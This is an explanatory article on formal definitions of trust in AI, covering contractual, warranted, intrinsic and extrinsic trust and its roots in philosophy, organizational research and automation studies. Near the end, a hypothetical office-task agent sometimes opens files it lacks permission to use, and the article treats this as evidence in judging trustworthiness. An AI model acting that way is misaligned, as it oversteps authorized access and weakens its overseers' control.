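# Formal definitions of contractual, warranted, intrinsic and extrinsic trust in AI

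## What trust meant before it was defined for AI

A person trusts an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they depend on it to do something that matters, expect it to do so, and know that it might not. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) formally defined this trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that all trust in an AI is contractual, meaning that the person trusts the AI to keep a contract, which is a stated or implied description of what the AI should do. The trust is warranted if the AI's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. Warranted trust is intrinsic when it comes from the AI's reasoning, and extrinsic when it comes from the AI's observed behavior.

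Most of the ideas behind these terms are older than the AI systems they now apply to. They come from moral philosophy and from research on workplaces, cockpits and factory controls.

### Who trusts whom to do what

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three places, because people tend to trust others with some things and not with everything. A patient may trust her doctor to prescribe the right drug but not to repair her car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the political theorist Russell Hardin's version, "A trusts B to do X". A is the trustor, B is the trustee, and X is the task. The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, preferred to say that A trusts B with some valued thing C, such as a child, a secret or a stamp collection. She admitted that her formula fits some cases awkwardly, because it is not always clear what C is.

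The third place, what is entrusted, also limits what the trusted person may do. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because the parents did not entrust him with decorating the house.

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, illustrate this with Zholia Alemi, who practiced as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients did not know this and very likely trusted her. Trustworthiness also exists without trust when a prejudiced listener refuses to believe an honest and competent speaker. Researchers who study trust in machines therefore cannot use a survey of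 users' confidence as evidence of how well a system works, or an accuracy test as evidence of what users think of it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier's essay is best known for a contrast between trusting people and merely relying on them. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there, counting on other people's fear of the new security guards to keep the food safe. They still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill toward you, and not only on their habits, fears or interest in profit.

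The difference shows in how people react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier writes that those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". According to the paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most of the literature ignores being let down and treats betrayal alone as the mark of trust. Being let down is milder than betrayal and perhaps more common. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his small son to jump into a swimming pool and then fails to catch him. The father, who bore no ill will, let the boy down by misjudging what the two of them could manage, and the boy goes on trusting him.

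Baier drew from these cases what she called a first approximation, that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Critics argue that relying on someone's goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel any goodwill toward them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Many philosophers still agree with Baier that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but have looked for a better factor than goodwill. Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, for instance, look to the trustee's commitments. Others hold what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, which need no extra factor. They define trusting a person as simply judging that the risk of relying on him is low, whatever his motives.

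This choice matters a good deal once the trustee is a machine. On Baier's account, an owner only relies on her alarm clock, because a clock that fails to ring can disappoint her but cannot betray her. A risk-assessment view does not distinguish between people and clocks in this way. In her 1991 lectures, Baier compares a mother who unfailingly attacks anyone who endangers her child to "a well-programmed robot", and insists that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. The trustor gives the trustee some discretion and waits to see how the trustee uses it. A husband whose bank sends his wife the same flowers every birthday, on a standing order, is dependable but exercises no discretion, and Baier thinks his wife could say only with some irony that she trusts him to remember the date.

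### Having something to lose

Organizational researchers needed a definition of trust that they could use to study managers and employees, and they emphasized risk. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the outcome. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose. Somebody who asks a chatbot to suggest names for a goldfish has nothing at stake, so trust in this sense is not involved.

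Mayer and colleagues treat trust as the willingness to take a risk, which they distinguish from actually taking one. They also distinguish trust from cooperation, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts if she knows that a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing him bad news. Any account that bases trust on anticipating the trustee's behavior must therefore also require the trustor to be willing to depend on that behavior.

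In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's ability, benevolence toward the trustor, and integrity, meaning that the trustee holds to principles the trustor accepts. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone. The definition applies only to a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, a restriction that would later matter for AI.

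For Mayer and colleagues, trust does not depend on whether the truster can monitor the trustee, that is, check whether it has done its job. A supervisor who can see the whole shop floor may trust the workers there as much as one who never leaves her office. Many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the view that, beyond some threshold, the more a person checks on and constrains someone, the less she trusts him. Baier likewise calls trust an alternative to vigilance.

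### Too much trust and too little

Engineering psychologists came to the subject through accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators trusted the automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing part of their benefit.

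Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named both kinds of failure. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause of it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 checks involves a fault, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks, the alarm will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those will be false. Operators who learn to ignore it are neglecting a device that never misses a fault, but their reaction is understandable. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance.

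Lee and See tied these failures to trust, which they define as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They define reliance as behavior, such as switching the automation on or leaving it on. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. This sequence can break at several points. For example, an operator may trust a system fully and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what operators do, so inferring trust directly from behavior can mislead, since an operator may rely on automation because she is busy.

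Baier counts trust as one kind of reliance, whereas Lee and See treat reliance as something that trust may or may not produce. In both usages, a person can rely on something without trusting it.

The most influential idea in Lee and See's review is calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They draw it as a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Above the line is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Below it trust falls short, which may lead to disuse. (Lee and See label the shortfall "distrust", a word that Jacovi and his co-authors reserve for a positive belief that the system will not do its job.)

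Two further measures refine the picture:

- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a system goes from 60 to 95 percent correct and its users' trust barely moves, resolution is poor.
- Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions. A user with high specificity might trust a translation program with French and not with Finnish.

The graph depends on trust and capability sharing one scale, which is far from obvious when a questionnaire measures trust and a percentage of correct answers measures capability. It also compares only their levels, so a user whose trust matches the system's capability by luck counts as well calibrated. Calibrated trust therefore need not be warranted trust as defined in 2021.

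### Opaque models and the promise of explanations

Engineers wrote the rules that a traditional autopilot follows, so in principle they can look them up. Much of recent AI instead uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting model then handles new cases. If the model is a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, a person can trace each decision. A large neural network may contain billions of numbers, and its developers can print out every one of them and still be unable to tell why the model refused a particular loan. Such a model is opaque, whether or not a company also keeps it secret. As a remedy, many researchers propose transparency, which Durán and Pozzi describe as revealing a program's hidden workings and causal connections so that people can understand it and form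 beliefs about its outputs.

An explanation of a model is information about how the model reached an output or how it works in general. The field that produces such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. One of its methods, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image or text that most influenced the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a smaller loan request that would have been approved. Other methods identify the training examples that influenced an output, or generate a reason in ordinary sentences.

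An explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes the process that actually produced the output. For example, a credit-scoring model might reject an applicant because of her postcode, while the explanation gives her low income as the reason. The applicant may well believe this, and the wording won't reveal the error. To detect it, someone has to test the model by raising only the income in the application, then changing only the postcode, and checking each time whether the model still rejects her. This tests only one case, and an explanation can also be partly faithful, for instance if it names the right factors but doesn't show how the model combined them.

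Around 2020, papers on explainability commonly claimed, in Jacovi and colleagues' summary, that a key motivation of XAI is to increase users' trust in the AI. Jacovi and colleagues complain that the literature seldom worked out what such trust consists of or how explanations would produce it. They had some reason to stress this gap, since their own paper offers a definition, but others have described the field similarly. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, call increased trust one of the primary goals of XAI, if not the primary one, and cite studies in which explanations failed to raise trust consistently and in many cases lowered it. They also found that research on programming assistants still rarely defines trust, and that some of it equates trust with the share of suggested code that developers accept. In Lee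 and See's terms, that share measures reliance, since a programmer with a deadline may accept code she does not trust.

The promise to increase trust also didn't specify when more trust would be good. If a faithful explanation shows that the credit model judges people by their postcodes, a loan officer who cares about fair decisions should trust the model less. A researcher who scored explanations by how much they increased trust would count this one as a failure and rate the false explanation about income higher.

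## Trust as the belief that an AI will keep a contract

Katherine Hawley was one of the philosophers who looked for a better way than goodwill to distinguish trust from reliance. In 2014 she proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates her view with a woman who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to count on the leftovers, but he would only be relying on her, because she never committed to feeding him.

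For Hawley, commitments can be spoken or unspoken, weighty or trivial, and some come with a role rather than from a promise. A commitment can also be to someone other than the trustor. Jonathan Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, repeats her example of a friend who promises your daughter a lift home from a party. If you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on that lift, you trust the friend, although she promised you nothing.

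On this view, a confident prediction is not enough for trust. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert, where everyone knows that no rules apply. One may feel sure that the other will not shoot. But neither has committed to sparing the other's life, so Hawley thinks trust and distrust would both be out of place on this point.

Tallant kept Hawley's condition that the trustor believes the trustee has a commitment, but loosened her condition that the trustor relies on the trustee to meet it. In his main counterexample, Hilary considers ordering a Christmas present from an online retailer that promises delivery by Christmas. She knows the staff and is sure they would keep the promise, but she buys from a local shop because she wants to support it. She trusts the retailer without relying on it. Tallant's revised definition therefore requires the trustor to believe in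 the commitment and either rely on the trustee or believe that she could if she needed to. He revised Hawley's definition of distrust as well. Kelsall later dropped actual reliance altogether and defined trust as the belief that if the trustor were to rely on the trustee to keep the commitment, the trustee would keep it.

### The definition clause by clause

Jacovi and colleagues took the term "contractual trust" from this literature. In Tallant's paper, it means only that one party trusts another to do a particular thing, rather than trusting them in general. Jacovi and colleagues use the term more literally, to mean that the trustor expects the trustee to keep a specific contract.

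Jacovi and colleagues also changed what the trustor has to believe. Hawley's trustor believes that somebody has a commitment, whereas their AI user believes that the system can do what the contract describes. (Philosophers dispute whether software can have commitments at all.) The two accounts also define trustworthiness differently. According to Metapsychology's review of Hawley's 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, an unreliable person is not automatically untrustworthy, because untrustworthiness is a vice of character. Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as capability alone, so an AI that cannot keep a contract is untrustworthy with respect to that contract.

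Their formal definition has three variables. H is a human, M is an AI model and C is a contract. M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C. H trusts M contractually to C under these conditions:

- H perceives that M is trustworthy to C.
- H accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H perceives a risk.

It is natural to read all three conditions as required for trust, since the paper elsewhere calls the belief in M's trustworthiness a prerequisite. Strictly, though, the wording makes perception and acceptance together sufficient, and only perceived risk necessary.

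The perception clause concerns what H believes about the AI's ability, and H may be wrong. This focus on ability lets the definition handle a case that Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, raised against Hawley's account and his own earlier one. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner when a friend texts her that the delivery company means well but has a very poor record. It is too late to make other plans, so she can only hope the food arrives on time. She still believes that the company has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it, so both commitment accounts imply that she trusts it. Yet she firmly believes that the food will be late. If the company were an AI, Jacovi and colleagues' definition would give the more plausible answer, that her trust ended when she read the text. Tallant's remedy was to replace commitment with obligation, so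 that the trustor must believe that the trustee ought to do the thing and would do it if called upon.

Whether Hilary meets the vulnerability clause depends on what accepting vulnerability means. If it means being willing to depend on someone, as in Mayer and colleagues' definition, she may well trust the retailer. If it means actually depending on someone, she does not, because she has ordered nothing and stands to lose nothing. Jacovi and colleagues write that the user must depend on the AI on some level for there to be a risk, which favors the stricter reading. On that reading, a woman who thinks a translation program is excellent but hires a human translator because he is a friend does not trust the program, though Tallant would say that she does.

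Jacovi and colleagues define a risk as an undesirable event that is possible but not certain. H has to see both that the event would be bad for her and that it could occur. In their example, an AI produces credit scores. A loan officer who uses a score risks lending to someone who later defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher rate for it. Oddly, this clause means that a user who thinks an AI can never fail perceives no risk and so does not trust it, however heavily she depends on it.

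Jacovi and colleagues also apply this clause to their own field. They checked whether each task in ERASER, a set of seven language tasks used in research on explanations, takes a person real effort and whether a wrong answer would harm anyone. Only two or three tasks met both conditions. One is reading a clinical trial report to find out whether a treatment changed some outcome. They chose the cut-offs by judgment and used text length as a stand-in for effort, so the exact count matters little. But under this definition, researchers who ask people whether they trust an AI with a trivial puzzle are not asking about trust.

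### A classifier that is right half the time

H trusts M in order to anticipate that M will keep the contract. Papers on explainable AI often describe this as trust that a model is correct, which sounds like trust in its accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues argue against that reading with the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

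They give only the overall figure. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the example works, with 1,000 cases split evenly between two groups.

| | Coin-flip model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (500 cases) | about 250 right | 450 right (90%) |
| Group B (500 cases) | about 250 right | 50 right (10%) |
| All 1,000 cases | about 500 right | 500 right (50%) |

A user who sees only the bottom row has no reason to prefer either model. If an explanation shows her how the biased model treats the two groups, she can accept its answers in Group A, where it is right nine times out of ten, and ignore or even reverse them in Group B. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing the model's output in Group B turns 450 wrong answers out of 500 into right ones. She would then get 900 of the 1,000 cases right with a model that is only 50% accurate overall. No explanation could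 help her do this with the coin-flip model, because its errors follow no pattern.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes, rather than trust in its general performance. They note that a model can also provide this access by attaching a probability to each answer, if the probabilities match how often it is right.

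The explanation did not alter the model, so the simplest interpretation is that the contract changed. The model never kept the contract "classify cases correctly", but it was already keeping the contract "classify Group A correctly" nine times out of ten before anyone noticed. Later in the paper, Jacovi and colleagues describe the case differently. They hold that an explanation can create a capability by revealing such signals, and so make the AI more trustworthy. This works if M is the model together with its explanation, but if M is the model alone, the explanation improved only the user's knowledge of it.

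The example also shows that "capable of maintaining the contract" is not precise enough for a statistical system. In Group A, the biased model breaks the contract "be right every time" 50 times but keeps the contract "be right at least 90 percent of the time". A contract for such a system therefore has to state a rate. Alternatively, trust itself can be treated as a matter of degree. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) lists a definition on which trust in a contract is appropriate if the person's estimate of how likely the system is to keep it equals the actual likelihood. A user who thinks the biased model has a 90 percent chance of being right about a Group A case would have appropriate trust in it.

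### Explicit contracts, contexts and broad trust

Contracts in this sense may be implicit or explicit. Most users of a navigation app have never written down what they expect from it, but they can still trust it. Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in an AI must make the contract explicit. Suppose a survey finds that users trust a medical chatbot more after an update. Some may mean that its advice is sound, others that it will keep their symptoms private. Until the researchers specify which, nobody can check whether the chatbot deserves the higher rating.

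The contract also determines what evidence would help. Jacovi and colleagues mention analyses of how many neurons, the small computing units in a network, are responsible for a prediction. Such an analysis is relevant to the AI's efficiency, and therefore its sustainability, but it probably reveals nothing about whether people with disabilities can use the system.

A contract can cover something other than the task the model was trained for. For example, a model that classifies medical samples poorly may still reveal strong correlations between certain attributes and one of the classes, giving researchers leads about causes. These researchers trust the model to find correlations worth investigating.

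Jacovi and colleagues draw useful contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which have seven requirements, including transparency, accountability, and privacy and data governance. They break each requirement into narrower factors and look for existing documents and explanation methods that could support trust in each factor. They list model cards, standardized summaries of how a model performs, for a high level of accuracy. As of 2021, they had found neither a type of document nor a method for "fallback plan and general safety", which shows that naming a contract can be much easier than finding evidence about it.

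Even a named requirement may not be explicit enough. Researchers have several formal measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. A developer who promises a fair credit model without specifying a measure has not yet stated a testable contract.

Contracts also depend on context. A medical classifier may do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with features that were rare there. The model can then keep the contract "classify this sample correctly" only for the first kind of sample, though the wording is the same for both. Jacovi and colleagues leave context out of their formula for readability and treat it as part of C. This is reasonable notation, but it means a user has to know what the training data looked like to tell which contract applies to her case.

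Broad trust in a system is then trust that it will keep many contracts. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents well and sure that it will crash when a document gets long. He could not give a single answer to whether he trusts the program, only a separate answer for each contract.

The account fits less well with the discretion that Baier thought essential to trust. In her example, the parents who hired a babysitter had no contract with him about the color of the nursery, and no list made beforehand would have covered everything he might do with good intentions. An implicit contract such as "do nothing that we would obviously object to" can fill some of the gap, but it is about as vague as the word "trust", and it would be hard to design a test of whether an AI keeps it.

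### Whether the belief is enough

At one point in their paper, Jacovi and colleagues define trust in an AI more briefly, as the belief that it will uphold a set of contracts. This definition leaves out vulnerability, and so does their informal description of contractual trust as a belief that the trustee will stick to a contract.

In their review of 65 articles, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues sort the many kinds of trust in the literature into beliefs, intentions and actions. They place contractual trust among the beliefs and quote Jacovi and colleagues' short, informal description of it rather than the formal definition.

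The two versions differ on whether someone with nothing at stake can trust an AI. Suppose an auditor has tested a diagnostic program for a hospital and concluded that it works. She trusts it under the short version but not under the formal definition, because none of its mistakes will affect her. Jacovi and colleagues follow the formal definition when they discuss experts. They say an expert can check that a model reasons as it should, much as a teacher grades a student, without trusting it.

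The short version has some merit. If the auditor fell ill and became a patient at the same hospital, her opinion of the program would not change, yet the formal definition implies that she would only then begin to trust it. Kelsall's conditional belief avoids this result, and a belief is easier to measure with a questionnaire than accepted vulnerability is.

But the short definition does not fit the rest of the paper or the review that adopted it. About 78 percent of the user studies that Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues examined included some risk for participants, usually points they could win or lose, or a performance-based bonus. Where there were no consequences, they write, it is "difficult to argue that users in such studies demonstrated trust at all". That complaint makes sense only if trust involves more than a belief about what the AI will do. The formal definition should therefore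 take precedence, and the brief statements should be read as shorthand for it.

### Who writes the contract

The definition has symbols for the user, the model and the contract, but none for whoever wrote the contract. However, Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, and they recommend that developers state which contracts their models maintain. They also warn that a user may silently assume a contract that the developer never meant to uphold.

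Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a brief and assumes that every case it cites exists, but the developer has offered only a tool for producing fluent drafts. The lawyer trusts the chatbot to keep a contract that it cannot keep, and Jacovi and colleagues classify such trust as unwarranted. The chatbot could do everything the developer promised, and the lawyer might still submit a brief full of invented cases. A user can also fail to trust a chatbot to do something it was built to do. For example, a company may have built its chatbot to delete conversations after an hour, while a user who doesn't know this withholds details that the chatbot needs to help her.

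A third case shows how much this definition differs from Hawley's. A chatbot may correct Welsh grammar very well, although its developer never tested it on Welsh or advertised it for that use. If a student depends on it for her homework, then on Jacovi and colleagues' definition she trusts it, and it keeps the contract. For Hawley, she is more like the colleague who counts on the leftovers, relying on the chatbot without trusting it, because nobody breaks a promise to her if an update ruins its Welsh. Jacovi and colleagues meant the word "contract" to imply an obligation, but their formula doesn't include one. The obligation has to come from something the developer has actually undertaken.

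Developers who write the contracts also decide what counts as trustworthy. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the papers, and safety in three. These counts are weak evidence about what companies promise, because they reflect researchers' interests. The credit example illustrates the concern about power, since the lender and developer may agree on a contract about defaults that applicants have no part in writing, even though their loans depend on the score.

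Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, extends the idea from single contracts to what he calls a trustworthiness profile. This is the whole collection of contracts that a system has to maintain, which its designers typically specify. His sample contracts are much more definite than "be accurate" or "be fair":

- Accuracy stays above 90 percent.
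- The false positive rate is at most 7.5 percent across demographic groups.
- The system is available 99.9 percent of the time over any 30 days, and no single outage lasts longer than 10 minutes.

Ferrario also gives each system a level of trustworthiness that can change over time. In a toy case where only accuracy matters, the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 when it is between 70 and 90 percent, and 0 below that. The biased classifier from the table would score 0 if its contract covered everybody and 1 if it covered only Group A.

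Ferrario uses profiles to decide whether two AI systems are the same system. They must do the same technical job, have the same profile and be at the same level. In one of his examples, a company offers a question-answering assistant in one country and then launches it in another with stricter rules. The engineers retrain it on regional data, filter what it may discuss and add a new "user safety" contract. The chief executive calls it just another version of the original. The engineers call it a different system, and Ferrario thinks they may have the better case. If they are right, a customer who trusted the assistant at home and then uses the version abroad is dealing with a new trustee, even though the name and screen are the same.

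The single level is the weaker part of the proposal. Ferrario describes two parcel-sorting machines that may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety but count as identical because their overall levels are equal. A warehouse worker standing next to one of them would care which contract it keeps best. The overall level hides the kind of differences that Hoffman wanted to keep apart in his word processor example, whereas the profile lists each contract separately.

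Some developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, these are explicit contracts, and a user can read them before deciding what to entrust to the model. They are mostly prose rather than thresholds like Ferrario's, so people may disagree about whether a given answer complies. They also describe what the company intends, so a user who reads that a model should be honest still needs evidence that the model can keep that contract.

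Tests can show that a model is not trustworthy. Suppose a developer tests a model that carries out office tasks on its own, and the model sometimes opens files it has no permission to use. The contract here is roughly "do only what you have been authorized to do", and the developer now has evidence that the model cannot always keep it. Deciding whether that is bad enough to hold back the release raises the same difficulty as the 90 percent classifier. A model that stays within its permissions in 99 tasks out of 100 breaks a contract that allows no exceptions, and someone has to decide whether the contract allows any. When an AI acts on its own, one exception may do serious harm. The test also doesn't show whether the model can keep other contracts. The same model might write excellent code, and a programmer could reasonably trust it to do so on a computer where it has no access to anything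 else.

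## Warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness

A model may keep a contract, and a user may trust it to do so, without the first fact having anything to do with the second. She may simply like the look of the program. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "warranted" to separate her from a user whose trust comes from what the model can do. With H, M and C again standing for the human, the model and the contract, their definition has two parts:

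- H's trust in M to keep C is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it.
- This holds if it is "theoretically possible to manipulate M's capability to maintain C" so that H's trust in M will change. Otherwise, H's trust is unwarranted.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists instead judge trust by its outcome, calling it justified if the trusted person did not betray it. This makes it hard to say whether someone was trustworthy if she was able and willing to keep a promise but failed because she caught a cold. Jacovi and colleagues think they can use a stricter, causal definition for AI because an AI has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time may be wrong about the only case a user gives it, much as a cold can make a capable person fail. But chance is a good reason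 to define warranted trust by its cause, for both people and software.

### Causes and interventions

Jacovi and colleagues call their definition "interventionist", but they do not cite the philosophers and computer scientists who developed that account of causation. Its central idea is that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains "the right way" with a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. Yet nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, as opposed to merely observing that X has that value. In his notation:

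P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

The change to X has to be surgical, meaning it can affect Y only through X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure first and then sets a barometer's needle to match will still find that low readings coincide with storms, although the needle doesn't cause them. A drug trial can go wrong in a different way if taking any pill makes patients feel better, because they will then recover more often when the experimenter gives them the drug, even if the drug is useless.

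The same notation can express warranted trust. Let K be M's capability to keep C, let T be H's trust, and let B be the background circumstances, such as what the program looks like and how often H uses it. H's trust is warranted if there are two levels of capability, k₁ and k₂, for which

T[do(K = k₁), B] ≠ T[do(K = k₂), B]

This translates the 2021 definition into the encyclopedia's terms, since Jacovi and colleagues give no formula. Where chance affects what H sees, T has to be her expected trust, averaged over what she might see. The condition requires only that the two values differ. Critics later objected that it doesn't require trust to move in the right direction or by a sensible amount.

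### The polished interface

In the 2021 paper's main example, a user trusts a model to make correct predictions and works with it through a visual interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the two often go together, but neither improves the other. The budget is their common cause, as air pressure is for the barometer reading and the storm.

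Suppose two doctors trust the same accurate program equally. One trusts it because its screens are clear and elegant, the other because she has watched it make correct predictions. If someone secretly made the program's predictions worse without changing the screens, the first doctor would trust it as much as before, while the second would begin to doubt it. Only the second doctor's trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a finding by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

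The example works only if the model's accuracy is the only thing the company changes. If the company cut the whole budget, the screens would get worse along with the model, and the first doctor would lose trust because of the screens but appear to be responding to accuracy. Announcing the change would also spoil the comparison, because doctors may trust the model less just from hearing that it has become less accurate, as patients may feel better just from taking a pill.

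The first doctor may have a sensible reason for her trust. A company that spends this much on its screens has probably spent a lot on the model too, she may think, and if the two budgets really are linked, the interface is some evidence of accuracy. But a company can also put an excellent interface on a poor model, and users who go by the interface will not notice the difference. By the causal definition, trust that rests on the interface is unwarranted even where the interface happens to be a good guide to accuracy.

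A user may also trust a model because she trusts the people who built it. Jacovi and colleagues treat this as trust between people, with the AI as a stand-in. They apply "warranted" only to trust in an AI, so they consider it ill-defined whether this trust is warranted. But the interventionist test still seems to apply. If the model became less trustworthy but the developer kept its reputation, her trust in the model would probably persist, and it would then fail the test, as trust in the interface does.

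### Unwarranted trust that never fails

The first doctor's program may stay accurate for as long as she uses it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that her trust would then never be betrayed, but is still unwarranted. Her trust would be justified if it were judged by outcomes.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi connect this with Gettier cases, a well-known problem in the theory of knowledge named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In these cases, a person has a true belief and good reasons for it, but the belief is true only by luck. For example, someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago forms a true belief about the time and has good reason to consult the clock, but few people would say that she knows the time. For Ferrario and Loi, the causal link between an AI's trustworthiness and the belief that it is trustworthy separates beliefs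 that merely happen to be true from those that are true because the AI is trustworthy.

Like the person with the stopped clock, the first doctor is fine until something changes. If she moves to a hospital where the software has equally elegant screens but a worse model, she will trust that one too. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a user's success in anticipating a model may depend on something that is missing in other situations. For the same reason, they think it dangerous to rely only on tests of simulatability, in which a user predicts the model's output for a given case. A high score shows that users can predict the model, but not why they trust it.

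They also hold that trust in an AI is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. Ferrario and Loi find this too extreme, because unwarranted trust may sometimes benefit everyone it affects. For example, a nervous patient who follows a program's sound advice because its interface is friendly is better off than one who ignores the advice. That seems right for a single occasion, but encouraging such trust is a much riskier policy for designers, because the same friendly interface would lead her to follow bad advice.

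Tim Miller, who wrote the 2021 paper with three others, has since drawn the distinction more loosely than its definition allows. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) uses a table to sort cases into four boxes by whether the person trusts or distrusts the machine and whether the machine is trustworthy. He labels the box for a trusted and trustworthy machine "warranted trust", and both doctors would go into it. His accompanying text repeats that the trustworthiness must cause the trust and that coincidence is not enough, but a researcher who used only the table would count lucky trust as warranted.

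### Changing the model and measuring again

Simply asking people how much they trust a model cannot reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

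Suppose researchers set a model's accuracy to three levels in turn, have two groups of people work with it at each level, and ask them to rate their trust from 0 to 100. The more their trust changes with the model's accuracy, the more of it is warranted.

| Accuracy of the model | Average trust, Group 1 | Average trust, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 80 |
| 75% | 74 | 80 |
| 90% | 91 | 80 |

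When accuracy rises by 30 points, Group 1's trust rises by 33, or 1.1 points of trust for each point of accuracy. Group 2's trust does not change. By this test, Group 1's trust is warranted, and Group 2's appears to come from something other than accuracy, perhaps the interface.

The researchers could easily have missed this if they had studied only one model. If that model had been 80 percent accurate, Group 2's average of 80 would have looked like perfect calibration.

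The researchers chose to lower accuracy to 60 percent, and trust would presumably have fallen further had they lowered it to 30 percent. The 33-point drop therefore does not mean that 33 of Group 1's 91 points are warranted and the other 58 are not. The figure is useful mainly for comparing groups that went through the same change in accuracy.

Group averages can also mislead, since the definition is about one person's trust. Suppose half of Group 2 rated their trust at 70, 80 and 90 as accuracy rose, while the other half rated it at 90, 80 and 70. The average would be 80 at every level, even though everyone's trust had responded to the model. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the same people's trust at each level.

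A good explanation may lower trust, as in the case of the credit model that went by postcodes. Miller therefore turns the second step into a requirement for any study of whether explanations improve trust. He describes two designs in which researchers vary the model, often by adding random errors to its answers:

- In the within-subject design, each participant gets to know a better and a worse model, along with the explanations. She then chooses which of them will do each of a series of tasks, without seeing their answers first.
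- In the between-subject design, each participant gets to know one model and chooses between relying on it and doing the task herself.

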